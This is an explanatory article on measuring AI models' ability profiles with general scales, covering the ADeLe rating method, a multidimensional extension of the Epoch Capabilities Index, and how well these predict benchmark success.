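If a company tests its models separately for biology, hacking and AI research, the scores already form a crude ability profile. But 60% on a virology test and 60% on a hacking test may be very different levels of skill, and either score would fall if the test-maker added harder questions. A more useful profile needs scales that stay the same from one test to the next. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for building such a profile, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

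### From test questions to a profile

ADeLe starts by rating each question on 18 rubrics, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%.

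Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then run a model on all the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand, one dimension at a time. Most questions demand several abilities, so the plot for each dimension includes only questions in which no other ability is demanded at a higher level. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the points and take the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of 3,785 questions dominated by natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its success rate below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

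A model's scores in an ability profile also don't depend on which other models are tested. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adding new models and benchmarks can shift the scores of old ones, which the ADeLe Team considers a serious weakness.

Each level is meant to correspond to the size of group needed for a 95% chance that at least one person gets the answer right. At level 3 the group is 10³ people, which means that about 3 people in 1,000 would succeed. At level 2 it is 10² people, or about 3 successes in 100. Zhou and colleagues call this a ratio scale, but that is doubtful, because level 4 is twice level 2 when measured by the exponent and a hundred times level 2 when measured by group size. The levels may not always follow the definition either. The paper suggests that a classic test of understanding false beliefs might be level 4 for understanding other minds, though nearly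 every adult passes it.

High ability scores are also less certain than low ones. The best of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o1, often succeeded even at level 5, so the data don't show at what level it would stop succeeding. To complete the curves, the researchers assume that every model's success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this imaginary point half the weight in the fit. Current models are far stronger than o1, so their profiles would depend mostly on that assumption until someone adds harder questions.

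The 15 profiles show differences that an average would hide. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and at picking out relevant information, even when they were small. A small reasoning model can therefore be better than a large ordinary one at some abilities and worse at others, so that neither ranks above the other.

The ratings also help explain why a model's scores differ between benchmarks. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to measure with those they did measure. The highest overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none.

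### How well the ratings predict success

To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, on the 19 ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with a program that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a language model trained on the full text. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) added a simpler comparison, a predictor that used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

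The table gives the chance that each method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Information used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
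| Summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions are most useful when the questions are unfamiliar. As questions become less familiar, ADeLe's advantage over the two text-based methods grows, but its advantage over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05.

Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, using the measure in the table, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's score on new tasks was 0.85.

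Some of ADeLe's success has little to do with mental abilities. A predictor using only each question's unusualness, length and guessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

### Four abilities in one equation

Instead of choosing the abilities in advance, researchers can estimate them from benchmark scores. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics behind the ECI's curve, normally gives each test-taker one ability. The multidimensional version gives each test-taker several, and gives each benchmark a weight for every ability. With four abilities, the equation is

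expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty, and S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The score from pure guessing is g, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question.

A September 2026 extension of the ECI uses this equation and treats nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models. A single ability can't describe both people and models, because whoever had more of it would have the higher expected score on every benchmark. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which guessing gives 25%, while the best AI model in the data scores 95%. But on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, people score nearly 100% and many models do far worse.

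Two abilities are enough for a person to outscore an AI model on one benchmark and score below it on another. Suppose the person has an ability of 3 in puzzles and 0 in science, and the model has 0 in puzzles and 3 in science. One benchmark depends only on puzzle ability and the other only on science ability, each with a weight of 1, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. The person should score 88% on the puzzle benchmark and 27% on the science benchmark, while the model should score 27% on puzzles and 88% on science.

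The extension's builders named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
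| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the newest models on them |

Models' lead over experts in science is partly due to better recall. The chemistry questions range over a whole field, and experts score only 43% on them, compared with 81% for the best model. The experts' lead in fluid intelligence may no longer hold, given GPT-6 Astra's later results on the newer ARC-AGI-3.

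The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, by about 1,000 points (±33) on a statistical measure of fit. But the data included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis handles worst, so the improvement would probably be smaller among AI models alone.

The extra axes are also unstable. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the builders first ran the fit several times, they got two different sets of axes. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, every run produced the same four axes, but a version with three axes still gave different results between runs.

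Even then, the ten final runs split into two groups that fit the scores equally well but placed people differently. In six runs, the best AI models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, and in the other four they had not. More human test results would help to settle this, but more runs of the same analysis would not.

### Which abilities, and how many

Researchers have not agreed on the number of abilities. ADeLe has 18 dimensions, the ECI extension has four, Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, and factor studies have found from one to eight factors.

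Google DeepMind's framework, set out by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It proposes a way to test AI systems on these faculties and relate their capabilities to human abilities. Co-author Shane Legg had tried with Hutter in 2007 to define intelligence as a single quantity. The framework was still partly a plan when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, because they launched a public hackathon at the same time to build the tests. The ADeLe Team considers the framework better grounded than the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues but objects that neither has general scales like ADeLe's.

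One way to choose between lists is to compare how well they predict results. In ADeLe's data, six of the 19 ratings predicted almost as well as all of them, scoring 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. But the most useful ratings differ between models. The demand for logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' results but wasn't among the top ten for DeepSeek's. A short list that works for today's models could therefore predict the next generation's results poorly.

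A profile with badly chosen dimensions can be worse than a single number. In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated the questions on six types of use, such as summarizing and technical assistance. These ratings scored 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.56 on new benchmarks, well below the single difficulty rating. They describe what a question is for, which is a poor guide to its difficulty.

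Human ability categories may also suit machines badly. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, which are standard in human testing, because they thought these reveal little about AI systems. No human trait corresponds to a model's number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores. The statistical model had no dominant general factor and predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that didn't separate size from ability. This is good evidence that researchers should use what they know about how AI models are built, not just copy the methods psychologists use on people.

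### Rules for combining abilities

We can't tell from a profile whether a model will succeed at a task without a rule for combining the abilities. For some tasks, one ability can make up for another. For example, we can recognize a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing helps when the light is poor. Other tasks require all the relevant abilities.

The four-axis equation adds abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once did not converge when fitted to the data. An intermediate version could be fitted only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse. These results are only weak evidence that abilities make up for each other, because the data are sparse and each benchmark score averages over many different questions.

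ADeLe's ratings of individual questions allow a more direct test. In an example from the paper, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages predicts success. Zhou and colleagues predict failure, because the model's second ability is two levels below what the question demands.

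They also tested formulas that turn the gap between each ability and the question's demand for it into a probability and combine the probabilities. In the example, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their average is 67%, their geometric mean 52% and their minimum 12%. Across the real questions, the average scored 0.741 on the measure used in the earlier table, the geometric mean 0.738, and a rule between the two 0.757. The choice of rule made little difference on these questions, most of which resemble exam questions.

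It could matter much more for a harmful task. Suppose making a particular weapon requires at least level 4 in both biology and planning.

| Model | Biology | Planning | Average | At least 4 in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Y | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |

Only Y can do the task alone. A threshold of 5 on the average would stop X and allow Y. Any threshold low enough to stop Y, such as 4.5, would stop X too. The rule that requires both abilities also depends only on the order of the levels on each scale, unlike an average.

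However, the two-ability rule can make X look safer than it is, because a skilled user or a second model could supply the planning that X lacks. An evaluator should therefore apply the rule to the model together with its likely users and tools, using the highest level of each ability that any of them has.

Testing errors also compound. If each test detects its ability 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the rule will flag only 81% of dangerous models. Setting both requirements a little below 4 would catch more dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones.

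### When one number predicts nearly as well

The case for profiles is weakest for reasoning models, the kind that matters most now. On new benchmarks, ADeLe's average lead over the single difficulty rating was about 0.08 for the nine ordinary models but less than 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For at least two of the six, the single rating did slightly better. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their questions cover. They may be right, but confirming it would require a larger set of questions.

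Zhu found that a single score predicts a model's overall result on another benchmark almost as well as several factors do. Profiles also require more testing. A full ADeLe profile requires running a model on all 16,108 questions, although a reduced set of 6,179 gives nearly the same result. The ECI can be calculated from as few as four benchmark scores, which are often already public.

Using a profile to predict success on individual questions adds a further cost, because a language model has to rate each new question against the rubrics. A company might want such predictions to decide whether to send each question to a cheap model or an expensive one. If the questions are short, rating them could cost more than having the expensive model answer them all.
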